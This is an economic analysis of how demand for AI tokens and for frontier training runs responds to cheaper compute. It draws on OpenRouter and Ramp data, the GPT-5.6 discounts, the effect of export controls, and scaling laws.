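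Hull and Sattath cite three studies of virtual machines, which are slices of data-centre computers that cloud companies rent to customers. Jiang, Lee and Zomaya estimated an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early public cloud in 2013. Jin, Peng and Wang (2026) found averages between 0.63 and 0.94 across groups of machines, with only one category of large customers slightly above one. Brand and colleagues (2025) estimated about 0.5 in a market where customers choose between on-demand machines and cheaper "spot" machines, which the cloud company can take back at short notice.

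If the price halved, customers would spend about 15% more at an elasticity of 1.2, between 4% and 23% less at the middle estimates, and 29% less at 0.5. So the two recent studies mostly show a partial rebound, and only the oldest fits Jevons's case. The oldest study's estimate may be higher because many firms still ran their own servers in 2013, and a price cut could persuade them to move to the cloud.

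These numbers could be too high or too low for AI. Jin and colleagues estimated how demand for one group of machines responds to that group's price, so their estimates include customers who switch from another group. Total demand for cloud computing should respond less. But the numbers could be too low for AI because firms take time to redesign software around cheaper machines, and because a language model can gain a lot from ten times as much computing, while a payroll system gains little.

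### Comparing sellers of the same model

Evidence on tokens is more directly relevant. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), the most careful study of them, uses data on prices and daily usage from OpenRouter's marketplace.

Sellers set prices with demand in mind, so a simple comparison of prices and usage would mislead. A company with a popular model can charge more for it, which makes it look as though customers don't mind high prices. Economists call this price endogeneity. Demirer and colleagues reduce it by comparing companies that host the same model. Anyone with enough chips can download an open-source model and sell its use, and some models had more than 20 hosts. If one host cuts its price from one day to the next and the others don't, a difference in model quality can't explain the change in usage.

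This method gave elasticities just above one. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully eliminate endogeneity. A host might, for example, change its price on days when demand is unusual for some other reason. They conclude that Jevons's paradox is unlikely to hold for the whole market in the short run. When a host cuts its price by 10% and sells 11% more tokens, some of those tokens would otherwise have come from a rival host of the same model. Total sales therefore rise by less than 11%, and the market's elasticity is probably below one.

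An elasticity near one is surprisingly low for sellers of an identical model. If customers compared prices every day, almost all of them would leave an expensive host. Many evidently stay, perhaps because they care about speed and reliability or because they rarely revisit their settings. Their response within a day or two is therefore a poor guide to their response over a year. The estimate also depends almost entirely on open-source models, because hosts of closed models nearly all charge the same price, so it is weak evidence about the frontier models whose sales help pay for the largest training runs.

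Demirer and colleagues found that, over a longer period, customers responded differently, by moving to better models. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price that customers paid per token stayed fairly stable during 2025. On an index of test scores, the score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 by the end of the year. These customers used the savings to get something more capable, much as AI developers have used cheaper chips. An elasticity that counts only tokens doesn't capture this improvement. Even so, nine-tenths of tokens in December 2025 came from models scoring about 0.6 or less, while the best available model scored above 0.7.

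Another estimate of the elasticity is much lower. Aubakirova studied 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter in *State of AI*. BestHub's *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs* summarises one result as a 0.5% to 0.7% increase in usage for a 10% lower price, which would be an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. The investor Tunguz (2025) took the weak relationship as a sign that closed-model companies can keep charging more for critical work. That interpretation is plausible, but a comparison of cheap and expensive models can't show what happens when one model's price falls. Expensive models tend to be better, which attracts customers the price would otherwise put off.

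### OpenRouter's figures for 2026

In late November 2026, OpenRouter published price elasticities for its whole marketplace. They fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth quarter to date, according to 聯合新聞網's *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026), which relays a MarketWatch report. Since the start of the year, token use had grown 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold.

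Dividing one by the other, tokens grew 5.8 times as much as spending, so the average price fell by 83%. An elasticity that turns a 5.8-fold price cut into a 44-fold increase in use has to satisfy

5.8^elasticity = 44

which gives about 2.15. If this were a true elasticity, halving the price of tokens would more than double what customers spend on them.

The 5.5 figure is not a price elasticity, because far more than the price changed during the year. An elasticity of 5.5 would mean that customers use almost 80% more tokens when the price drops by 10%, which is hard to believe of a small discount alone. In OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights, describes other changes during the period. Developers launched 362 new models on the marketplace between January and the end of September, more than in all of 2025. A new model that can do a job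 its predecessors couldn't brings in new use even if prices don't fall. OpenRouter itself was also growing, and customers who switch to it from another seller increase its token count without increasing total use worldwide.

Buyers also shifted toward open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Demirer and colleagues found that these models had about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. By late September 2026 they had about 60% of tokens but only 26% of spending, so an open-weight token cost roughly a quarter as much as a closed one. At those prices, the shift would lower the average price per token by about a third even if no seller changed its prices. Some customers surely switched because open-weight models were cheaper, which is a response to price. But they were buying a different product, often one that uses much less computing per token, so a 44-fold increase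 in tokens is probably a much smaller increase in FLOP.

Agents, which became the main source of OpenRouter's tokens in February 2026, may distort the figures more. An agent rereads much of the same material at every step, and sellers charge far less for these repeated, or "cached", tokens because they can reuse earlier computation. Suppose a firm uses a million tokens at $1 per million, then starts an agent that adds nine million cached tokens at 10 cents per million. The firm now uses ten times as many tokens, spends $1.90 and pays an average of 19 cents per million. The method above would give an elasticity of about 1.4, although every price stayed the same. The change in usage lowered the average price, but the formula assumes that the lower price changed usage.

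Most of the year's fall in the average price on OpenRouter came after March, which fits a change of this kind. By the end of March the price had fallen only about 15%, according to YipitData, a market data seller that attributes the decline to caching and cheaper models as well as to price cuts.

The fall in elasticity from 5.5 to 1.2 may still be meaningful, since it suggests that whatever was adding tokens faster than prices fell had weakened by autumn. OpenRouter attributes the fall to buyers learning to use computing more efficiently, and says demand remained strong. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, goes further and describes the elasticity as falling ever closer to zero while spending flattens. Kedrosky's two claims are inconsistent, because flat spending means an elasticity of one. At 1.2, a 10% price cut still raises spending by about 2%.

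### The GPT-5.6 discounts

A sudden price cut on some products but not others is more informative about how buyers respond than a year of averages. OpenAI launched three versions of its GPT-5.6 model on 9 July 2026: Luna, the cheapest, Terra, in the middle, and Sol. From 27 July to 14 August, customers who bought Terra or Luna through OpenRouter paid half price. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI also cut its list prices on 30 July, by about 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra. With both discounts, Luna cost about 90% less than at launch for most of the sale, and Terra about 60% less. Sol's price did not change until 17 August, so it can serve as a comparison.

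The usage figures below come from OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. The last two columns follow from them and from the discounts.

| Model | Price in the sale, relative to launch | Daily tokens, relative to before the sale | Spending, relative to before | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10% | 13.8 times | about 1.4 times | 1.1 |
| Terra | 40% | 5.6 times | about 2.2 times | 1.9 |
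| Sol | 100% | 1.1 times | about 1.1 times | none, as the price stayed the same |

The discount was only 50% for the first three days, and usage might have grown a little anyway, as Sol's did. Allowing for both gives elasticities of about 1.2 for Luna and 1.8 for Terra. Each applies to a single model, though, and a customer who switches from another model to Luna raises Luna's usage without using any more AI.

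OpenRouter tried to separate new use from switching by looking at market shares. Terra and Luna's combined share rose from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens on the marketplace. Competitors' combined share fell by 5.3 percentage points and the share of OpenAI's other models fell by 1.9, so OpenRouter concluded that roughly three-quarters of the gain came from outside OpenAI.

The shares could have changed this way even if no customers switched between companies, because shares always add up to 100%. Suppose the marketplace handled 100 tokens before the sale, of which competitors had 92.9 and Terra and Luna had 0.7. If Terra and Luna then gain 7.7 entirely new tokens while everyone else sells the same amount as before, their share rises to 7.8%, as it really did. Competitors' share falls from 92.9% to 86.3%, a bigger drop than the real one, even though none of their customers have left.

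The volumes suggest that some customers switched from other models. Use of OpenAI's models other than Sol fell slightly, and Anthropic's volume declined while most other companies' rose. Some customers may also have come from outside OpenRouter. Its prices normally match what sellers charge directly, but during the sale a company could save half by buying there. It is unknown how much of the increase was new use, so the estimates of 1.2 and 1.8 are best read as upper limits on how much that price cut raised total demand for tokens.

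Usage after the sale makes even these numbers look unreliable. When the half-price offer ended, the prices of Terra and Luna doubled, though OpenAI's list-price cuts remained. Yet their daily usage over the next six days was 38% higher than during the sale. In a thread on 28 August, OpenRouter attributed this mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. Terra and Luna had so little usage before the sale that a handful of companies could also have produced much of the increase during it.

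### What American companies spend

American companies that use Ramp's cards paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens by September 2026, down from $1.15 in March, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenRouter's average in September was 14 cents, so Ramp's customers probably buy much more from the frontier developers. Their spending is therefore probably better evidence of the revenue that could pay for large training runs.

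Companies' spending on tokens jumped 42% in July and then rose only 1.5% across August and September. In October it was 1.65% higher than in September, while the average price fell 21%, according to Freedom Bunker. Companies therefore used about 29% more tokens in October, which implies a price elasticity of demand of about 1.1. They behaved roughly as if they had a fixed budget for AI. The break that Ramp's Eric Glyman declared was a fall in this elasticity to about one.

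The elasticity estimate depends on the dates used. UA.News reports that Ramp's data also show an 8.9% rise in spending from 23 September to 23 October. If the price fell by the same 21% over those weeks, the elasticity was nearer 1.4. Tunguz (2026) reports in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that, over a longer period, Ramp's customers used 11.1 times as many tokens and spent 4.7 times as much. These figures imply a 58% price fall and an elasticity of 2.8, but Tunguz puts the price fall at 43%, which would make the elasticity 4.3.

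Customers' sensitivity to price can't have changed as abruptly as the monthly figures suggest. The mix of models in use shifted when new ones arrived in July, and again as frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Companies were also setting budget limits for employees and sending simpler requests to cheaper models.

According to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026), Ramp's Ara Kharazian said that AI companies give discounts to big customers, and that these could lower prices "without driving additional volume". A customer that had already planned its usage would pay less for the same amount.

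One per cent of companies account for 80% of this spending, which would be only about 700 of the more than 70,000 businesses Ramp tracks. In September those companies spent $9,568 per employee, 3% less than in July. Companies in the middle of the range were still increasing their spending, but from a level of only $12 to $15 per employee a month. The flat total therefore mostly reflects a few hundred heavy users, many of them start-ups with venture funding. Their budgets could change quickly for reasons unrelated to the price of tokens.

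### From tokens to training runs

Even a perfect estimate of the price elasticity of demand for tokens would not give the elasticity for training runs. Customers respond to the price of tokens, which can fall while chips get more expensive, as happened in 2026. A developer planning a training run has to consider how much all future customers together might pay for a better model.

Demand for tokens affects the size of training runs through revenue. Suppose the cost of computing halves, and a developer passes the whole saving on to customers and keeps spending the same share of its revenue on its largest run. If the elasticity for tokens is 1.2, revenue rises by 15%. Each dollar spent on training also buys twice as many FLOP, so the run grows 2.3-fold (2 to the power of 1.2). At an elasticity of 0.5, revenue falls by 29% and the run grows only 1.4-fold. Under these assumptions, the elasticity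 for the training run is the same as the elasticity for tokens.

The first assumption fails in a price war, because token prices then fall faster than costs. OpenAI attributed its July price cuts to more efficient computing, including a 20% lower cost of serving the model and more than 15% better efficiency in generating tokens. If these gains are separate, together they lower the cost per token by about 30%, far less than the 80% cut in Luna's list price. At an elasticity of 1.2, an 80% price cut raises usage 6.9-fold and revenue by 38%. Even with a 30% lower cost per token, the total cost of serving customers rises 4.8-fold. The developer takes in more money but may have much less left for training, unless serving customers was a very small part of its costs before the price cut or investors make up the difference.

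## What can be inferred about demand for frontier training runs

There is no published measurement of the price elasticity of demand for training runs. Economic models of AI include elasticities for computing, but their builders chose or derived the numbers instead of measuring them. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, try values of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2, and justify the lower two with earlier studies of internet services and Bitcoin. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, conclude that demand for compute is "super-elastic", but in their model, customers respond to cheaper tokens by building agents that use far more of them. That result is about running models, so we can infer little from it about training them.

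Any estimate of demand for training runs therefore has to be indirect. It could start from how fast runs have grown, what customers will pay for the finished models, or an event that made chips more expensive for only some developers.

### Growth in the size and cost of runs

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6). Its dashboard *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found slower cost growth over a longer period. They estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (interval 2.0 to 2.9), counting chip costs only for the part of the chips' working life that each run used up.

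If cheaper compute had caused all the growth in run size, the elasticity would follow from two growth rates:

elasticity = ln(yearly growth in FLOP) / ln(yearly growth in FLOP per dollar)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With fivefold growth in runs and the 49% growth in chip performance per dollar, this gives 4.0. The intervals around the two growth rates allow anything from 2.7 to 5.8. The periods don't match either, since the series for chips starts only in 2023. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, took a figure of 37% for chips from the same dashboard in May, which would make the ratio 5.1.

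This naive ratio leaves out improvements in training methods. Epoch AI estimates that the FLOP needed for a given level of pre-training performance falls about threefold a year. On that estimate, effective compute has grown 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year, and the effective compute a dollar buys has grown 1.49 × 3, or about 4.5-fold. The ratio becomes ln 15 / ln 4.5, or 1.8 (1.9 with the 37% figure). This ratio is fairer because developers pay for a good model, regardless of how many operations it takes to train.

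Neither number is an elasticity, because developers and investors also came to expect much more from AI over the same years. If the true elasticity were one, cheaper chips would have increased the size of the largest run by 49% a year and left spending on it unchanged. Rising expectations would then have to account for all of the 3.5-fold annual growth in spending, but the naive ratio would still be about 4.

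The computing a dollar buys grew by 6% a year until the middle of 2024 and by close to 100% a year after that. If training runs grew fivefold a year throughout, the ratio of their growth to the growth in computing per dollar, both measured in logarithms, was about 28 in the first period and 2.3 in the second. Developers' sensitivity to price can't plausibly have changed that much in a few months. A better explanation is that they were following plans that depended little on the current price of chips.

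The duration of frontier runs has also grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in run size since 2018 to longer training. Without the increase in duration, run size would have grown 3.6-fold a year and the naive ratio would be 3.2. This source of growth will probably end soon, since Epoch calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense and expects frontier developers to reach that length around 2027.

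Cheaper compute and better methods could explain the growth without any rise in expectations, though the evidence doesn't show that they did. Hao and Merrill model a monopolist that picks the most profitable size of training run, with customers who each buy only if the AI model is good enough for them. If the price customers will pay rises with the logarithm of the AI model's quality, the most profitable spending on training can grow by at most about 4.1-fold a year at recent rates of progress. Under their most generous assumption about customers, the limit is 7.6-fold. Actual spending grew 3.5-fold a year, which is within both limits. Hao and Merrill conclude that growth was too fast for the logarithmic case, but they compare a limit on growth in dollars with the fivefold growth in FLOP. Because 4.1 is only an upper limit, growth below it doesn't show that lower prices were the cause.

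Morand, Névéol and Ligozat make a similar inference about energy in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025). They estimated the energy used to train 234 models and found that it had risen exponentially even as chips became more efficient. This is consistent with a rebound, as they say, but energy use would also have risen if developers had been planning larger runs anyway.

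Recent growth may also have been slower than these trends suggest. In July 2026, Epoch still listed xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Fivefold annual growth would have produced a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's data and shows the cost of the most expensive run rising only about tenfold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026. At that rate the cost doubles each year, whereas growth of 3.5-fold a year would have raised it more than sixtyfold over the same period. If the tenfold figure is right, the naive ratio falls to about 2.7, or 1.5 with better methods included. But the slowdown could be partly or wholly due to missing data, because developers disclose less than they used to and the chart omits any record-breaking run that outsiders can't estimate.

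The inference also assumes that developers could buy as much compute as they wanted at the going price. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry could not meet full demand, even though the largest cloud companies were heading for nearly $700 billion in capital spending that year. In such a shortage, the size of a run depends partly on how many chips the developer can get, so the naive ratio may understate how strongly developers would respond to lower prices if chips were plentiful.

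So far the leading developers have been able to grow faster than the chip supply. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5-fold. Epoch AI notes that most of the world's AI compute still belongs to others, and that the top developers' growth will depend more directly on chip production once they use a much larger share. A developer planning a larger run would then also push up the price it pays, and past growth rates would be even weaker evidence of its demand.

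### From demand for AI to demand for compute

A developer wants compute for what it helps to produce, so its demand for compute depends on customers' demand for AI. Economists call this derived demand. The Hicks–Marshall formula, named after the economists John Hicks and Alfred Marshall, describes it for a firm with two inputs, here compute and researchers:

elasticity of demand for compute = s × η + (1 − s) × σ

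In the formula, s is compute's share of the developer's costs and η (eta) is the price elasticity of customers' demand for AI. The elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, σ (sigma), is the percentage rise in compute per researcher when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' pay.

Suppose compute makes up 70% of the cost of producing AI and its price falls by 1%. The total cost then falls by 0.7%. If the developer passes this saving on to customers and η is 1.2, roughly what OpenRouter's latest figures give for tokens, customers buy 0.84% more. To meet that demand with the same mix of inputs, the developer needs 0.84% more compute and 0.84% more researchers. If σ is 2.6, the developer also replaces some researchers with compute, which adds 0.3 × 2.6 = 0.78% to its compute use, for a total increase of about 1.6%. If σ is zero, because every researcher needs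 a fixed amount of compute, the increase stays at 0.84%. Since the price of compute fell by 1%, the developer spends more on compute in the first case and less in the second.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to find out whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips. Their data consist of 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over that decade, and firms used far more of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58.

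Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the current best model. Such experiments became more expensive even as each FLOP got cheaper, because the best models grew quickly. In this version, they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The table shows how the estimates vary with the data. The last column applies the formula to the σ for raw compute, with s = 0.7 and η = 1.2.

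| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier-size experiments | Elasticity of demand, raw compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 | 1.6 |
| 2020 onwards (16 observations) | 1.49 | −0.77 | 1.3 |
| Without 2024 (23 observations) | 2.64 | −0.13 | 1.6 |
| DeepMind only (11 observations) | 2.30 | −0.01 | 1.5 |
| A different measure of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 | 1.1 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 | 1.7 |

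The figures for raw compute are less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they describe these results as qualitatively similar. A σ of 0.89 would make compute and researchers complements instead of substitutes, and the estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be one or lower.

A more serious problem is that firms rarely disclose how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every firm and year. Their figure for research compute is therefore training compute divided by three, and 2.58 describes how training compute per employee changed as compute got cheaper relative to wages. That relationship is closer to what matters here, but it is also a form of the naive growth ratio, since training compute grew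 partly because expectations did. The correction using local wages may not remove this problem, because wages were rising during the same years.

The fixed ratio weakens the other version even more. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-size experiments a firm can run never changes in the data, so the data can hardly show whether firms would run more of them at a lower price. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The ratio is also doubtful. It implies that training takes three-quarters of the two combined, whereas Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 analysis which found that final training runs account for a minority of research and development compute. A wrong but constant ratio would not change the estimated σ, but a ratio that shifted over the decade could distort it.

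Both estimates also end in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research before 2025. By October 2026, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Agents run on compute, so compute has probably become a better substitute for researchers. But a developer that replaces researchers with agents needs more chips for inference, which may leave fewer for its largest training run. The formula covers all of a developer's compute, so it applies to the largest run only if that run's share of the total stays the same.

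The other two terms are also uncertain. For GPT-4, Fattorini and colleagues found that chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI has since broken down the spending of three AI companies but could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from the rest. If compute's share, s, has risen to 90%, σ matters much less, and the elasticity is between 1.1 and 1.3. If s is 0.7 and η is 0.5, the lowest of the estimates for rented cloud machines, the range is 0.35 to 1.1. The formula also assumes that cheaper compute does not change researchers' pay. When developers compete for a small number of researchers and drive up their pay, some of the saving on compute goes to the researchers, which weakens the response to cheaper compute.

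### Export controls as a price shock

A sudden price change that affects only some developers would avoid many of these problems. American export controls look like such a change. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia has designed weaker chips to comply. One of these, the H20, offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar in Epoch AI's data, so a Chinese developer that could buy nothing else would pay about three times as much per FLOP.

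If DeepSeek had paid three times the American price per FLOP to train V3, which used a tenth of the usual compute, the implied elasticity would be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. But DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, according to its technical report. The H800, made for the Chinese market before the H20, has slower connections to other chips than the H100 but does arithmetic about as fast, so DeepSeek's price per FLOP was probably well below three times the American one. The H20's price is also a poor guide to the price of training, because many customers bought the chip for its large, fast memory, which is useful for running models.

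Chinese developers also have much less money. According to Epoch AI, the six leading ones together take in roughly a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If a developer has a tenth of the income and spends the same share of it on its largest run, that run will use a tenth of the compute, even if chips cost the same everywhere. The difference in income would explain the whole gap in compute without any response to price.

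Export controls also limit quantities directly. Purchases of the H20 fell from $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $0.2 billion in the third because in April the American government began to require a licence to export the chip. Epoch uses a single price for the H20 throughout, so its data could not show a price change, but no plausible increase would make customers cut their purchases by 95% within two quarters. Some Chinese firms rented chips in other countries or bought Huawei's, so outsiders don't know what price they faced.

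A study might compare how quickly Chinese and American training runs grew before and after each change in US export controls. The results would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first controls, and expectations of AI then rose in both countries, probably by different amounts.

The swings in chip rents during 2026 affected developers everywhere, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. The swings may also have been too short to change training plans. The H100's spot price fell 41% from its peak in May and then recovered 20% from its June low, according to Citadel Securities' *Elastic Expectations*. A developer that plans a run many months ahead and rents chips on multi-year contracts has little reason to change the run because spot rentals are cheap for a few weeks.

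### The range that remains

The elasticity of demand for the largest run is probably between about 0.4 and 1.8. The lower figure comes from the derived-demand formula when customers respond weakly to price and researchers can't be replaced. At the upper figure, cheaper chips and better methods would explain all the recent growth in run size, with no contribution from rising expectations. Expectations clearly did rise, so the true value is probably well below 1.8, unless chip shortages held developers back a great deal.

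This range includes one, so the rebound may already be partly failing, with developers wanting to spend less on their largest run each time compute gets cheaper and growing budgets hiding the effect. If expectations stopped rising while chips improved by 49% a year and methods threefold a year, an elasticity of 0.4 would shrink the largest run by about 40% a year in FLOP. At an elasticity of one, the run would grow by 49% a year, and at 1.8 it would keep growing about fivefold a year.

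The most useful data would be developers' own records of how their planned runs changed when a supplier quoted a different price. Failing that, the FLOP count of each large run and the contract price the developer paid would help. Epoch AI's figures suggest, for example, that Google gets about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar from its TPU v6e chip as a buyer gets from Nvidia's GB300. If Google and a rival were otherwise identical, Google's largest run would be about six times the rival's at a price elasticity of two, but only 1.6 times at 0.5. Google's real cost advantage is smaller, because it could rent those chips to customers instead. Google also rarely discloses how much compute it uses to train its models.

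## Whether a larger run is still worth its cost

How strongly a developer responds to cheaper compute depends on what it gains from a larger run. Researchers have measured fairly well how much a model improves with more compute, but they know much less about how much revenue the improvement adds.

### What a larger run adds

During pre-training, developers track a model's loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. A team led by Jared Kaplan found in 2020 that loss falls as a power of the compute used, a result that *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) sets out along with its later revision. In its simplest form, this scaling law is

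loss = E + k × C^(−a)

where C is the run's FLOP, and k and a are constants that researchers fit to experiments. E is the loss that remains after any amount of training, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Suppose the removable part of the loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −a, with a equal to 0.1. If it is 1.00 at 10^25 FLOP, it falls to 0.79 at 10^26, 0.63 at 10^27 and 0.50 at 10^28. The first tenfold increase removes 0.21 and the last removes 0.13, although the last takes a hundred times as much additional compute. Halving the removable loss takes about a thousand times the compute. It would take about a hundred times if a were 0.15, and about a million times if a were 0.05.

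The scaling law assumes that developers divide compute sensibly between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan's team thought that model size should grow much faster than the amount of text as compute increases. In 2022 another team found that the two should grow at the same rate, and tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which used the same training compute but had 280 billion parameters and a quarter of the text. A run with ten times the compute therefore needs about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text, which the developer may not be able to find.

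*Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that a power law formalises diminishing returns, since each additional unit of compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. Cheaper compute could still keep producing larger runs, because a smaller gain can be worth having at a lower price.

### From a scaling law to an elasticity

The following is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose a developer chooses the compute C that maximises

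V(C) − p × C

where V(C) is what the finished model earns after the cost of serving customers, and p is the price of compute. The best size is the one at which a further FLOP would earn exactly what it costs, so V′(C) = p. How that size responds to the price depends on the shape of V.

If value grows as a power of compute, V = A × C^b with b between zero and one, the marginal value of compute equals its price when A × b × C^(b − 1) = p. The run size C is then proportional to p^(−1/(1 − b)), so the elasticity is 1/(1 − b). If value grows with the logarithm of compute, V = A × ln C, the condition is A / C = p. Spending, p × C, then always equals A, so the elasticity is exactly one.

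On the least favourable of these curves, customers pay in proportion to the reduction in loss, so V = M − B × C^(−a) and no model can earn more than M. The condition becomes a × B × C^(−a − 1) = p, and the elasticity is 1/(1 + a), which is between 0.95 and 0.87 for values of a between 0.05 and 0.15.

| How value grows with compute | Price elasticity | Run after the price halves | Spending after the price halves |
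|---|---|---|---|
| As a power, with b = 0.5 | 2 | 4 times | Doubles |
| With the logarithm | 1 | 2 times | Unchanged |
| Towards a ceiling, with a = 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.9 times | Falls by 6% |

Under the ceiling curve, suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP earns $10 billion less than a perfect one would. When 10^26 FLOP costs $280 million, the most profitable run uses 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP and costs about $890 million. If the price of computing halves, the most profitable run grows to 6 × 10^26 FLOP and costs about $840 million. Spending falls only slightly, even though the developer's earnings are approaching a limit.

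Diminishing returns of this kind produce at most a mild partial break. A full break happens only if further improvement becomes worthless. If the customers Eric Glyman of Ramp described will pay nothing extra for ability beyond what accounting needs, a developer trains a model to that level and stops, so the elasticity is zero.

The value of additional compute could also fall quickly without reaching zero at a precise point. Suppose each additional 10^26 FLOP, instead of each tenfold increase, removes 63% of the remaining gap to the ceiling. Halving the price then adds about 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP to the best run, however large it already is. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would grow by only 14%, an elasticity of about 0.2, and spending would fall by 43%.

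A drop in demand can be mistaken for a low elasticity. If the $10 billion in the example shrank to $5 billion while the price of compute halved, the best run would stay at 3.2 × 10^26, even though the developer was as sensitive to price as before. The example also leaves out that cheaper compute lowers the cost of serving customers, which would raise V and make the response to price somewhat stronger.

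### Which curve the evidence fits

The best evidence on capability comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combines test scores for 179 models from 38 benchmarks into a common scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. To isolate the effect of compute, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. A tenfold increase in compute raised the score by about 0.39 on average, more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

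*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that capability has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude. If customers pay the same amount for each additional point of capability, value also rises with the logarithm of compute, and the elasticity is one.

A developer whose customers pay for correct answers would be nearer the ceiling curve. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. With each tenfold increase, a model that starts at 50% would rise to 69%, then 83%, then 91%. Near the top, the share of wrong answers falls roughly as C^(−0.34), where C is compute, which implies an elasticity of about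 0.75.

The result is very different if customers pay in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can do. Ho and colleagues found that METR's measure of task length grows exponentially with their capability score. Combined with the Llama results, this implies that task length grows as C^0.62, so a tenfold larger run could handle tasks about four times as long. The elasticity would be 2.6, or from 1.8 to 3.8 depending on which Llama generation one uses.

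The high figure is less reliable than the other two. The link between scores and task length comes from models that also had newer methods, so more compute alone might lengthen tasks by less. A developer may also collect only part of what longer tasks are worth to its customers. Still, value doesn't have to rise that steeply with compute to explain the past growth of training runs. An elasticity of 1.8, the top of the range inferred earlier, corresponds to a model that becomes about 2.8 times as valuable with each tenfold increase in effective compute.

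Returns could also weaken at sizes where researchers have little data. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models into halves by compute, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 1.10 in the smaller half and only 0.47 in the larger. This may be a sign of weakening returns, but each half contains just 61 models, and the compute of the biggest closed models is partly guesswork. Random errors in those guesses would reduce the measured gain even if the true gain hadn't changed.

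### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Earlier generations of OpenAI's GPT each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February. Many people took this as a sign that larger runs had stopped working.

GPT-4.5 improved roughly as much as scaling laws predicted. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, draws a trend line through eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, and places GPT-4.5 on or slightly above it. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, which is 0.49 higher than GPT-4. The predicted gain from a tenfold increase in compute is 0.39.

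That was a poor result for a model released two years after GPT-4. The same researchers' central estimate is that better methods alone should have added about 0.6 over that period, though their range is wide. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

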